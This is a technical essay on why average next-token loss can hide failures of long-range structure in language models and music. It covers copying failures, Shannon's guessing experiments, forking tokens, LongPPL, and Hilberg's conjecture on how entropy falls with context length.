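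This advantage depends on the structure being easy to find. The method's running time grows steeply with the number of states. For larger models, Sharan and colleagues prove that any efficient algorithm needs about as much data as the counting method on some sources, assuming that a certain class of logical puzzles is as hard as experts believe. Much less data would be enough in principle, but no efficient algorithm could extract the structure from it. It is unknown whether plots and musical forms are easy or hard to find in this sense.

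The proposition is also informative only if $I$ is small compared with $L$. If the two halves of a novel shared 1,000 bits, the bound for a window of 100 tokens would be 10 bits per token, which rules out almost nothing. Whether $I$ stays bounded as real texts get longer is an empirical question. In practice, short windows are often enough for prediction. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that 75 to 80% of the tokens that language models predicted correctly and confidently needed no more than the last 96 tokens of context.

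### A wrong copy with a near-perfect score

Although a transformer can look back at its whole context, it can still give a single distant token too little influence. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a copying task. The model receives a string of bits such as 01010, followed by a stop symbol, and has to output the same string.

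Their proof relies on a theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). The theorem applies to transformers in which each token can draw only on earlier tokens, as in most chatbots, and in which the numbers that encode a token's position stay within fixed limits. The most common encoding, RoPE, meets this second condition. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a fraction $\delta$ such that if two prompts of equal length end in the same token and differ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of their tokens, the model's next-token probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$. This fraction depends on the model but not on the length of the prompts. In a long enough prompt, changing one token other than the last therefore hardly changes the next-token probabilities.

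Suppose a model confidently copies a string of $N$ zeros, and someone changes one zero in the input to a 1. If $N$ is large enough, the model's probabilities barely change, so it outputs $N$ zeros again and the copy is wrong. Yet the log-perplexity of the correct answer, which is its average loss per digit, barely rises. The loss on the other $N-1$ digits is almost the same as before, and the large loss on the changed digit is divided by $N$. If the model gave that digit a probability of one in a million, the loss on it is about 20 bits, which adds only 0.002 bits to the average for a 10,000-digit string.

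The proof needs several conditions:

- There is an infinite string of which the model copies every initial stretch correctly. On each bit, the probability of the right answer exceeds one half by at least a fixed margin.
- The model always outputs its most probable token.
- The software keeps every probability above some tiny positive floor, so that no single loss is infinite.

The first condition is demanding, since transformers that copy short strings often fail on longer ones. The log-perplexity of the wrong copy approaches zero only if the model copies the original string with near certainty. At 99% confidence per bit, the proof guarantees a limit of at most 0.0145 bits. With random sampling, the same failure is likely if the chance of an error anywhere in the string stays small. Otherwise, the model is unreliable on the original string too. The theorem also gives no minimum string length.

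Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with about 4 billion parameters. They compared strings of zeros with strings of zeros ending in a single 1. As the strings grew longer, the model's probabilities for the two became more alike, and it became much less likely to copy the final 1. The log-perplexities of the two strings also moved closer together. The measurements were noisy, partly because Gemma sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early, but the overall trends agreed with the theorem.

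Pasten and colleagues looked for the same insensitivity in a more practical task. They gave models 100 Python functions, each in two versions, one correct and one with a single token changed to create a syntax error, and asked whether the code would compile. Llama 3 8B responded to the change in 21% of cases and phi-4 in none. This is weaker evidence than the copying test, because a model that is bad at spotting syntax errors would produce the same result.

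Much larger models also often fail at copying. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings of 128 to about 4,000 tokens, built from only two distinct tokens. These lengths are far below the models' limits, but all three failed on many strings, and their accuracy on the longer ones was often well below 50%. In a separate test with strings of 1,000 tokens, accuracy fell as the strings became more repetitive.

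Wen and colleagues studied small transformers to find out why. The transformers partly tracked positions and partly searched the input for the last few tokens they had written, then copied the token that followed them. This search works like the table for the looping melody. It finds the right place if no short run of tokens occurs twice, but finds the wrong place in a repetitive string.

Wen and colleagues showed that large models fail at copying, but they did not measure perplexity, so their results don't show that a good score hides the failure. They also largely removed the problem by changing how the model encodes positions. After fine-tuning on copying, a 1.4-billion-parameter model with the new encoding was nearly perfect on one of the repetitive tests. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model with the usual encoding on the same data had not been enough. This suggests the architecture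 is an important cause, alongside any weakness in the score.

### The last thousandth of a bit

This is consistent with Cao and Vempala's theorem that minimising next-token loss is enough to prevent any test of limited size from distinguishing a model's output from the data. The model that omits the coin-flip rule has an excess loss of 0.00069 nats, or about a thousandth of a bit, per token. Over 1,000 tokens, Pinsker's inequality limits the advantage of any test against it to 0.59, and the test that compares the first flip with the last has an advantage of 0.5. Even such a small excess per token therefore leaves room for a model to miss the rule entirely.

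Suppose a model has partly learned the rule, and its last flip matches the first with a probability between one half and 1. Its excess loss shows how close to the minimum a model's loss must be for the two flips to match that often.

| Generated sequences that break the rule | Excess loss per token (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.00015 |
| 1% | 0.000015 |

Training that reached the minimum loss would learn the rule. Cao and Vempala's result on improving a model with a test guarantees that a test with an advantage of 0.5 over 1,000 tokens can lower the loss by at least 0.00006 nats per token, and learning the rule lowers it by eleven times as much. But training that stops a thousandth of a bit per token above that minimum may miss the rule altogether. Other improvements would also lower the loss more than learning the rule does. Correcting the small bias between synonyms in the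 earlier example, 57% against 43%, would lower it by about fourteen times as much.

A per-token score also doesn't measure how much memory a long output needs. Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, study models that carry a memory of fixed size from one token to the next and update it from their own output. For sources with two hidden states, generating $T$ tokens with a total error of at most $\varepsilon$ requires a memory of order $\log(T/\varepsilon)$ bits, which grows with the length of the output. If the error allowed per token is fixed instead, as in comparisons by perplexity, the memory required doesn't depend on $T$. A model can therefore meet a perplexity target at any length without the extra memory needed to keep a long output, as a whole, faithful to its source.

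In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped over a short period and then levelled off again. This drop came early in training for many tokens and later for progressively fewer, and it tended to come late for tokens that depend on a longer stretch of context. A small decrease in average loss near the end of training may therefore consist of large improvements on a few tokens, including some that depend on distant context.

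## Easy and hard continuations

A few hard tokens can account for most of a model's loss, because the many easy ones add almost nothing. Claude Shannon measured this unevenness with human readers in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He had a reader guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, choosing from the 26 letters and the space. After a wrong guess, the reader learned the correct letter and moved on. In one typical passage, the reader guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, or 69%, counting spaces as letters.

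Errors were most frequent at the beginnings of words and syllables. In the phrase "reading lamp", the reader missed the first three letters and then guessed every remaining letter correctly, including all of "lamp". Shannon attributed this pattern to the line of thought having more ways to branch at such points.

In a second version, the reader kept guessing each letter until it was right. Of the 102 letters and spaces in the passage, 79 took one guess and eight took more than five. In "motorcycle", the "m" took seven guesses and the first "c" took four, but the reader got all the remaining letters on the first guess. *The predictability of letters in written english* (2007) similarly reports that a letter deep inside a word has only about a quarter or a fifth of the entropy of the first letter.

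The number of guesses for each letter contains all the information in the passage. A second reader who always guessed in exactly the same order could recover the text from those numbers. The entropy of the text therefore can't be higher than the entropy of the numbers. Shannon also proved a lower bound for a reader who always guesses the most probable remaining letter. If $q_i$ is the share of letters that take $i$ guesses, with $q_{28}=0$, and $H$ is the entropy per letter given the text already known, then

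$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; H \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i\log_2 q_i.$$

The bounds differ because the same shares can arise whether the difficulty is spread evenly across letters or concentrated in some of them. Suppose a reader gets 80% of letters on the first guess and 20% on the second. If every letter is a choice between two options with probabilities of 80% and 20%, the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter, which is the upper bound. If 60% of letters are certain and the other 40% are coin tosses, the shares are the same but the entropy is only 0.4 bits per letter, which is the lower bound.

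Shannon applied the formula to 100 samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the reader knew the previous 14 letters, the lower and upper bounds were 1.2 and 2.1 bits per letter. In a similar test with 100 known letters, they were 0.6 and 1.3 bits, compared with 4.75 bits for a blind guess among 27 symbols. The samples were small. The lower bound also assumes that the reader guesses in the ideal order, which no human does, but Shannon's rough calculations suggested that the bound was loose enough to allow for this.

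### Betting on Bach

Predictability in music is also uneven. Manzara, Witten and James (1992), in *On the Entropy of Music*, ran a tournament in which novice, intermediate and expert musicians predicted the melodies of two chorales, or hymn settings, by Johann Sebastian Bach. Players bet a share of their capital on the next note, winning at fair odds if they were right and losing the stake if they were wrong. In the long run, the best strategy is to bet on each note in proportion to its probability, so a good player's bets amount to a next-note distribution. The growth of the player's capital then gives a single estimate of the log loss, whereas Shannon's guessing method gives only a range.

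In *Comparing Human and Computational Models of Music Prediction*, Witten, Manzara and Conklin (1992) compared the players with a program trained on 95 other chorales. The program combined about twenty descriptions of a melody, such as whether the pitch rises or falls and how far each note is from a reference pitch. On Chorale 151, people had a loss of 1.97 bits per note and the program 2.09. On Chorale 61, the figures were 1.53 and 1.77. People and the program mostly had trouble predicting the same notes.

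In Chorale 61, people's uncertainty was low at nearly every cadence, the formula that closes a phrase. In six of the eight phrases, it was highest on the first or second note after the previous cadence, because a new phrase can begin in several ways. Chorale 151 fits this pattern less well. Most of its peaks in uncertainty are in the middle of phrases, although the highest comes on the first note of the last phrase, where the melody leaps up by a minor seventh.

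People also had more information than the program, so the gap between them doesn't measure musical knowledge alone. People could see the rhythm of the whole melody in advance, which showed them where the cadences were, while the program used only the notes so far. The program gave the last note of Chorale 151 a probability of just 69%, although nearly all melodies end on the tonic, the home note of the key.

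A later program of this kind, IDyOM (Information Dynamics of Music), learns from a collection of melodies. For each note, it calculates the entropy of its prediction beforehand and the loss on the actual note. Both tend to rise where a new phrase begins, and researchers use these rises to locate phrase boundaries. However, a phrase in these chorales lasts only six to eight notes, so a model can learn where phrases begin without representing the form of a whole piece.

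### Half the tokens in a solution are almost certain

The contrast is even sharper when language models write out their reasoning. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, to Qwen3-8B, an open Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters. They collected more than a million tokens of its reasoning and computed the entropy of the next-token distribution at each one. For 50.64% of the tokens, the entropy was below 0.01 nats, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 99.9% on a single token. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672 nats, slightly less than the 0.693 nats of a fair coin toss.

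The top fifth of tokens therefore contributed at least 26 times as much to the total entropy as the bottom half. These figures describe how widely the model spreads its probabilities over its own writing, not how well it predicts text written by people.

The tokens with the highest average entropy were often words that join one step of reasoning to the next, such as "wait", "however", "because" and "thus", or introduce an assumption, such as "suppose". The tokens with the lowest average entropy were often word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. As in Shannon's experiment, the start of a unit was harder to predict than the rest of it.

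Wang, Yu and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because they think the choice of token at these points determines which line of reasoning the model follows. To test this, they changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random generation is. A temperature of $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Values above 1 make the distribution more even, and values below 1 favour the most probable token more strongly.

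In one experiment, researchers used one temperature for tokens with an entropy above 0.672 nats and another for the rest, and varied one while keeping the other at 1. Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy tokens reduced the model's scores on competition problems much more than lowering it at the other tokens. Raising it at the high-entropy tokens gave much better scores than raising it at the others, where a higher temperature could produce nonsense.

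The result for higher temperatures partly follows from arithmetic. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 60% and 40% change only slightly, to 55% and 45%. But if a correct token has a probability of 99.9% and a wrong one has 0.1%, the chance of the wrong one rises to 3%, so a thousand such tokens would contain about 30 errors instead of one. This would happen even if all the high-entropy tokens were choices between synonyms. The drop in scores at lower temperatures is better evidence that some of these choices affect the solution, because always choosing the likelier synonym should do little harm.

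A training experiment supports the same conclusion. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model writes several solutions, and training makes the tokens of correct solutions more probable. Wang, Yu and colleagues applied these updates only at the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. This worked about as well as updating at every token for the 8-billion-parameter model, and better for a 32-billion-parameter model, by 7.71 points on the 2024 competition and 11.04 points on the 2025 one. Updating only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

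The uneven pattern existed before reinforcement learning. In a 14-billion-parameter model, more than 86% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same before and after this training.

### Three reasons a token is hard

A token can be hard to predict because many continuations are acceptable, because the model lacks knowledge, or because the answer depends on distant context. The average loss of a model that sees only the recent context splits into three corresponding parts. If $x$ is the next token, $s$ the recent context, $d$ the distant context and $q$ the model, then

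$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(x\mid s)] = H(x\mid s,d) + I(x;d\mid s) + \mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The first term is the entropy that remains with the full context. The second is the information that only the distant context supplies, and the third is the model's error given the context it has.

The earlier example of the bar and the restaurant shows all three. Suppose a model's context doesn't include where the characters are, and the model hasn't learned what people usually order, so it gives each of the four possible orders a probability of one quarter. Its loss is 2 bits. Of this, 0.75 bits remain because the order is uncertain even to someone who knows the place, 1 bit comes from the place missing from the context, and 0.25 bits come from not having learned how popular each order is. More training could remove the 0.25 bits and a longer context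 could remove the 1 bit, but no predictor could remove the 0.75 bits.

The entropy of the model's prediction does not distinguish between these causes. Here it is 2 bits, and it would also be 2 bits if four orders really were equally likely everywhere. A prediction can also have low entropy and high loss. At one note in Chorale 61, the Bach program gave F a probability of 99.7%, but the melody went to G. The loss on that note was at least 8.4 bits, which added about 0.15 bits to the average loss per note for the 57-note melody.

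### Few uncertain tokens belong to a plan

High entropy is also a poor guide to which choices shape an argument. In the earlier example of two synonyms with probabilities of 57% and 43%, the entropy is close to 1 bit, but the choice changes nothing that follows. Entropy measures only whether several continuations are likely, but for a token to be a forking token in the strict sense, the choice must also affect what comes later.

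Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning*, classified tokens by their function instead. They took short phrases from a large collection of successful solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. They then kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions, assuming that planning phrases recur across many different problems. Typical examples are "let's try a different approach" and "we can use the fact that". They counted every token inside such a phrase as a planning token and every other token as an execution token.

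Most tokens in planning phrases were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy. But fewer than a tenth of those high-entropy tokens were in planning phrases, and many of the others were only variations in wording or calculation.

The method looks for stock phrases, so it probably misses some planning. A solver who writes "set k = b + c" may have made the decisive step in the proof, but the phrase is too specific to recur in many solutions. Wang, Xu and colleagues describe their list as precise rather than complete. More than a tenth of high-entropy tokens may therefore serve planning, but the share would have to be several times higher for entropy alone to identify planning tokens reliably.

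They also gave planning tokens extra weight in reinforcement learning. This raised the score of one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 2025 AIME problems from 60.0 to 65.1. It raised some of Llama 3.1 8B's scores and lowered others, so the benefit may depend on the model.

### Tokens that need distant context

Long-range structure should matter most at tokens that become much easier to predict when distant context is available. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls these "key tokens" and proposes LongPPL, a score that uses only them.

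LongEval tests whether a model can find a number in one line of a long list. Most of the answer repeats the wording of the question, so even a model with a short context can predict that part. In tests of two models, perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the answer had almost no relation to accuracy.

Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues needed another way to find the important tokens:

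1. A strong model predicts every token of a document twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only about the last 4,000 tokens.
2. A token counts as a key token if the full context raises its log probability by more than 2 nats, and if its log probability with the full context is above −2 nats.
3. The model under test predicts the document with its full context. LongPPL is its perplexity on the key tokens alone.

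The first threshold requires the full context to make the token more than 7.4 times as probable. The second requires the token's final probability to be above 13.5%, which excludes tokens that stay hard to predict even with the full context. A name that goes from 2% to 60% qualifies. A word that goes from 0.01% to 1% doesn't, and neither does one that goes from 50% to 99%. On LongEval, the first threshold alone separated answer tokens from the rest with 85.6% accuracy, and the two together reached 98.2%.

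In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens passed the first threshold, and the second can only reduce that share. LongPPL on these reports had a correlation of about −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a benchmark of tasks such as answering questions about long documents and summarising them. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores rose in a perfect straight line as LongPPL fell. For ordinary perplexity, the correlation was −0.11. On LongEval and RULER, where most tasks involve retrieving facts from a long text, the correlations were −0.85 and −0.83 for LongPPL. They were 0.31 and 0.33 for ordinary perplexity, so models with lower perplexity had a slight tendency to score worse.

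Part of this contrast may come from tokenizers. Of the nine models Fang and colleagues list, the four with perplexities above 5 have vocabularies of 64,000 tokens or more, while the other five have vocabularies of about 32,000. Larger vocabularies usually mean longer tokens, so ordinary perplexity might have done better if measured per character. Nine models is also a small sample for estimating a correlation.

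LongPPL depends heavily on how its key tokens are selected. Without the second threshold, its correlation with the benchmarks almost disappeared. When key tokens were selected using the model being evaluated, nearly all the models had similar scores. The method needs a strong model to select the tokens, and it can find only the dependencies that model already uses. If a twist in chapter twenty follows from a clue in chapter two but the strong model doesn't use that clue in its predictions, the words that reveal the twist are not key tokens. LongPPL is therefore good evidence of how well a model retrieves names, numbers and repeated phrases, but weaker evidence of how well it follows a plot.

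### Giving key tokens more weight in training

The same comparison of contexts can change what a model learns. Fang and colleagues multiplied each token's loss by the ratio of its probability with the full context to its probability with the short one, capped at 5. Tokens that gained nothing from distant context kept a weight of about 1. The weighting helped most with retrieval. In one experiment, they trained Llama 2 7B further on long books, and its accuracy on LongEval, a retrieval test, was 46% with the weighting and 24% without it. On the broader tasks of LongBench, the weighting changed scores by between −0.3 and 2.7 points across their experiments. It also added about 80% overhead to training.

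*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without such weighting. It compares small models trained with seven designs. In one, every layer could attend to the whole context, while in the other six, half the layers used a method that needs less computation, such as attending only to the last 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. Average loss was almost identical for all seven, but LongPPL differed widely early in training, and the design with the 2,048-token window was clearly worse than the others. The differences shrank with more training.

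Qiao and colleagues attribute the delay to the large window. If a model can predict most tokens from the last 2,048, training puts less pressure on its other layers to learn to retrieve anything from further back. This is a direct example of next-token training slowing the development of long-range ability. The match in average loss is less striking than it looks, though, because they measured loss on general web text and LongPPL on long government reports. Handling distant context badly would raise a model's loss only slightly on short web pages.

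### Small gains on many tokens

Focusing on key tokens does not always improve on the plain average. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which style of written solution would best teach a model to solve school mathematics problems. They compared 14 styles, from bare answers to long solutions that include checks of their steps, and measured how predictable each was for Gemma 3 4B before training. Low perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with later accuracy, compared with 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL.

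Prasad and colleagues suggest that the solutions were too short for LongPPL to help, since its short contexts of 64 and 256 tokens already covered them. But the average solution was longer than 64 tokens in 11 of the 14 styles and longer than 256 in eight. It may matter more that Fang and colleagues used LongPPL to compare models on the same documents, while this test compared different training texts for one model. A text can be easy to learn from because its words and steps are familiar, and a score that discards most of its tokens loses much of the information about how familiar they are.

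Distant context also affects far more than a tenth of tokens, if small effects count. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), Hu, Huang and colleagues tested three models with 6 or 7 billion parameters on six books, doubling the available context repeatedly. Each doubling lowered the loss on about 40 to 55% of tokens and raised it on about 35 to 46%, depending on the model and the context length. The net gain was small. For one model, Yi-6B, average loss fell from 2.105 nats per token with about 2,000 tokens of context to 2.015 with about 64,000.

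More context would raise even an ideal predictor's loss on some tokens. For example, a false clue in a detective novel makes the real culprit's name less probable. But more context can't raise an ideal predictor's average loss. Hu and colleagues found almost equal numbers of improvements and declines in prediction, which suggests that many of the small changes are close to noise.

The added text helped most with predicting nouns and adjectives, and it usually helped more with the first token of a word than with later ones. Tokens also became easier to predict when the added text contained more repetitions of the phrase they belonged to. The gains for nouns fit the idea behind key tokens, because a noun that names a character or a place is more likely to depend on an earlier chapter than a word such as "of" is. But repeated phrases can make a distant chapter useful even to a model that has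 no representation of the chapter's events.

Hu and colleagues also found that longer contexts made the models more confident, including on tokens they got wrong. Greater confidence can lower the average loss without any new information about the story. If a model's first choice is right 90% of the time but the model gives it a probability of only 80%, raising that probability to 90% lowers the loss even if its first choices stay the same. A small drop in average loss with more context is therefore weak evidence that a model has used anything particular from the earlier text.

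## How far back text and music depend on earlier material

Even 32 times as much context lowered Yi-6B's average loss only slightly. Either the model uses distant text badly or distant text has little to offer. To tell these apart, we need to know how well an ideal predictor would do with a given amount of context. Its loss is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token given the previous $N$:

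$$h(N) = H(x_{N+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_N).$$

If text depended only on the last 100 tokens, $h(N)$ would be flat from $N=100$ onwards, but it keeps falling if the first chapter still helps predict the twentieth.

### Hilberg's conjecture

In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted the results of Shannon's guessing experiment on logarithmic axes. About a dozen points lay close to a straight line. Shannon had thought that the curve levels off at around 100 letters, but Hilberg conjectured that it keeps falling as one over the square root of the context length:

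$$h(N) \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt N}.$$

Quadrupling the context would then halve the uncertainty. By the chain rule, the entropy of a block of $n$ letters is the sum of the conditional entropies of its letters, so $H(n) \approx 2c\sqrt n$. The information that two adjacent blocks share is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

$$I(n) = 2H(n) - H(2n) \approx (2-\sqrt 2)\,2c\sqrt n \approx 1.17\,c\sqrt n.$$

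Blocks 100 times as long share ten times as much information, and there is no upper limit.

Taken literally, the conjecture also means that uncertainty eventually falls to zero, so that someone who had read enough of a text could predict the rest with certainty. Dębowski (2011), in *Excess entropy in natural language*, considers this unrealistic, though he allows that he may be wrong. He prefers a relaxed version, in which only the shared information has to grow as a power of length. Suppose the uncertainty never falls below $h_\infty$ per letter, and $H(n) = h_\infty n + a n^\beta$ with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The terms in $h_\infty$ cancel, which leaves

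$$I(n) = (2-2^\beta)\,a\,n^\beta.$$

A text can therefore remain unpredictable forever even though its past and future share unlimited information. The amount they share depends on how quickly $h(N)$ approaches its limit. If the difference between $h(N)$ and its limit falls as $1/N^2$, the shared information is finite. If it falls as $N^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma$ below 1, the shared information grows as $n^{1-\gamma}$.

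If the mutual information $I$ between past and future text grew without limit, no hidden Markov model with a fixed number of states could describe the text. Sharan and colleagues' bound of $I/L$ on the error from predicting with only the last $L$ symbols would also be less reassuring, because $I$ would rise with the length of the text.

### Measurements up to 10,000 characters

The early evidence covered very short stretches of text. Ebeling and Pöschel (1994), in *Entropy and Long range correlations in literary English*, counted blocks of letters in *Moby Dick* and Grimm's fairy tales. The square-root law fitted well, but only up to blocks of 26 letters. Longer blocks hardly ever recur in a book of about a million letters, so counting them gives poor estimates of their probabilities.

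Language models make longer measurements possible. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) gave texts to four models and recorded the loss at each position. They used three open models (OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B) and a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they trained themselves. The texts came from C4 (a filtered crawl of the web), Wikipedia, BBC news, a set of narratives with summaries and analyses, and two poetry collections. A model's average loss after $N$ characters is an upper bound on $h(N)$.

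On the web text, the loss per character was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, or roughly 2,000 tokens. Three of the four models gave almost identical results beyond 1,000 characters. The loss fell much more slowly than the results for short contexts would suggest, but it did not level off for any of the models. The results on Wikipedia were similar.

Poetry was harder to predict, and the models' loss on it did seem to level off. Scheibner and colleagues leave open whether this comes from the poems themselves or from how much poetry was in the training data. The test passages were about 8,000 characters long, so one passage may also have contained several poems.

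As the context grew, a larger share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable, and the uncertainty of the others fell slightly. These two changes contributed about equally to the drop in average entropy.

Long-range gains also came late in training. In the model that Scheibner and colleagues trained themselves, the loss after short contexts soon approached its final value, but the loss after long contexts improved much more slowly. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer a likely reason. A model can learn that tokens $n$ places apart are related only if their correlation stands out from chance in the training data. With $P$ tokens of data, chance fluctuations have a size of about $1/\sqrt P$. In TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, correlations fell roughly as $n^{-0.88}$.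 Setting the two equal gives a usable context that grows as

$$n^* \propto P^{1/(2\times 0.88)},$$

so ten times the context takes about 58 times the data. This reasoning correctly predicted how fast the loss of small models would fall with more data, both on TinyStories and on Wikipedia articles. But the usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, and nobody has tested the formula at the scale of chapters.

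Cagnetta and colleagues also estimated how fast $h(N)$ declines over this short range. They found an exponent of about 0.33 for TinyStories and 0.27 for Wikipedia, compared with Hilberg's 0.5. At these rates, halving the loss that context can remove takes eight to fourteen times as much context, compared with four times under Hilberg's exponent.

An upper bound on entropy can fall even when the entropy does not. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that Scheibner and colleagues tested models on texts from different collections than the training data, so the losses need not converge to the entropy of those texts. A model trained on the whole web may need a few hundred characters to identify a text as an encyclopedia article, while an ideal predictor for Wikipedia would have that information from the start.

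Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) estimated the information shared between the two halves of a passage more directly in *L²M*, by comparing Llama 3.1 405B's loss on the second half with and without the first. In pre-1919 books and Wikipedia, the difference grew as a power of the passage length over thousands of tokens, as the relaxed conjecture predicts. The difference equals the true shared information only if the model's excess loss is the same in both conditions, which nobody can check for real text.

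If the growth is real, it limits which models can handle long texts. Chen and colleagues prove that a model's memory must grow at least as fast as the information that the two halves of a text share. A transformer meets this condition because it stores something for every token in its context. A recurrent network has a fixed memory, so it would have to be larger for longer texts. A model that meets the condition has enough room for the information but may not store the right information.

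### Chains and trees

An older measure of long-range dependence is the mutual information between two single symbols $d$ places apart. Lin and Tegmark (2016) show in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* that how quickly this information declines as $d$ grows depends on the kind of process that produced the sequence.

In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one. Take a chain with two states, A and B, that stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. After two steps, the probability of being in the original state is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. After $d$ steps it is

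$$\frac{1+0.8^d}{2}.$$

The correlation between symbols $d$ places apart is $0.8^d$, so it falls from 0.8 for neighbours to about 0.000014 at a distance of 50. The mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation, and at a distance of 50 it is about 0.00000000015 bits.

Lin and Tegmark prove that the mutual information declines exponentially with distance in every Markov chain that can reach all its states and doesn't run in a fixed cycle. The same holds for hidden Markov models. The second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities, here 0.8, sets the rate of decline.

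A hierarchical grammar behaves differently. Such a grammar starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces symbols with strings of further symbols, much as an author might divide a novel into chapters, scenes and sentences. Suppose each symbol, A or B, produces two new ones, and each of these matches its parent with probability 0.9. Two symbols $d$ places apart in the final sequence typically have a common ancestor about $\log_2 d$ generations back. The path from one to the other through the tree has about $2\log_2 d$ steps, so their correlation is roughly

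$$0.8^{\,2\log_2 d} = d^{-0.64}.$$

The decline is exponential in the number of steps through the tree, but that number grows only as the logarithm of the distance, so the decline with distance follows a power law.

| Distance | Correlation in the chain | Approximate correlation in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.000014 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | about $10^{-97}$ | 0.01 |

Lin and Tegmark found rough power laws in English Wikipedia, articles from the magazine *Slate*, a French collection and a partita by Bach. They acknowledge that the text results have a weakness, because most of the long-range information in Wikipedia seemed to come from formatting code and most of that in the French collection seemed to come from poems.

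The Bach sequence consisted of 5,727 notes, recorded only by pitch class (the note's name without its octave), with no timing. A power law in this sequence is weak evidence of musical form. If a piece changes key and stays in the new key for a while, notes hundreds of places apart will be related because they belong to the same key. And if a theme of 20 notes returns once after 800 notes, it supplies only 20 of the roughly 4,900 pairs of notes at that distance.

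Other measurements on text disagree about how fast the mutual information falls with distance. In *Moby Dick* and Grimm's tales, Ebeling and Pöschel fitted a decline of $d^{-0.37}$ between 25 and 1,000 letters. By their fit, though, the signal at 100 letters was only about a quarter of the level that chance alone produces in books of this length. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2017) reproduced the power law on Wikipedia's source code but not on Shakespeare or the *Wall Street Journal*. On those texts, the mutual information fell exponentially and levelled off after about ten characters.

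Each of those collections had fewer than five million characters, so noise may have hidden weak correlations at long distances. Scheibner and colleagues had around a billion pairs of characters for each distance. In the web text, they found that correlations were strong over the first five to ten characters and then declined very slowly, roughly as $d^{-0.12}$, out to thousands of characters. At this rate, a tenfold increase in distance reduces the mutual information by only about a quarter. The values for Wikipedia were smaller and seemed to drop faster beyond 1,000 characters.

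Measuring mutual information at long distances can also show weaknesses in a model that its average loss does not. Lin and Tegmark trained a recurrent network on Wikipedia and had it generate text. A similar network had a loss of about 1.4 bits per character, close to the 1.3 of the best compression software at the time. The generated text had about as much mutual information as real Wikipedia at short distances, but much less at long distances.

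However, distant symbols can be correlated even when a predictor needs only recent ones. In the two-state chain, symbols ten places apart have a correlation of 0.11, but symbols before the previous one don't help predict the next. The conditional entropy is 0.47 bits for any context of one symbol or more. Chen and colleagues give the extreme case of a sequence of identical tokens. The mutual information between two tokens is as high as possible at every distance, but the last token is enough for perfect prediction. A loss that keeps falling as the context grows is therefore better evidence of long-range dependence than a slow decline in mutual information with distance.

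### Topic and style without a plot

Even a real fall in conditional entropy need not come from a plot or an argument. Scheibner and colleagues compare one alternative to a mean-field model in physics, where each particle responds to a shared field instead of to particular other particles. In a text, the shared field would be something like its topic and style. Earlier words help to identify the topic, which makes some later words more likely, but no later word depends on any particular earlier event.

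For example, suppose each document is a series of flips of one coin with its own unknown bias. The order of the flips doesn't matter, but the early flips help to estimate the bias, so the conditional entropy keeps falling. After $N$ flips, the avoidable loss is about $0.72/N$ bits per flip. The information that past and future share grows without limit, but only as half the logarithm of the length.

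*Hilberg Exponents* (2014), a mathematical paper on Hilberg's conjecture, reports a test with a compression method. The information shared between earlier and later material grew as a power law for natural language, but only logarithmically for a source with a fixed number of unknown parameters. A few numbers for topic and style are therefore probably not enough to capture how later text depends on earlier text.

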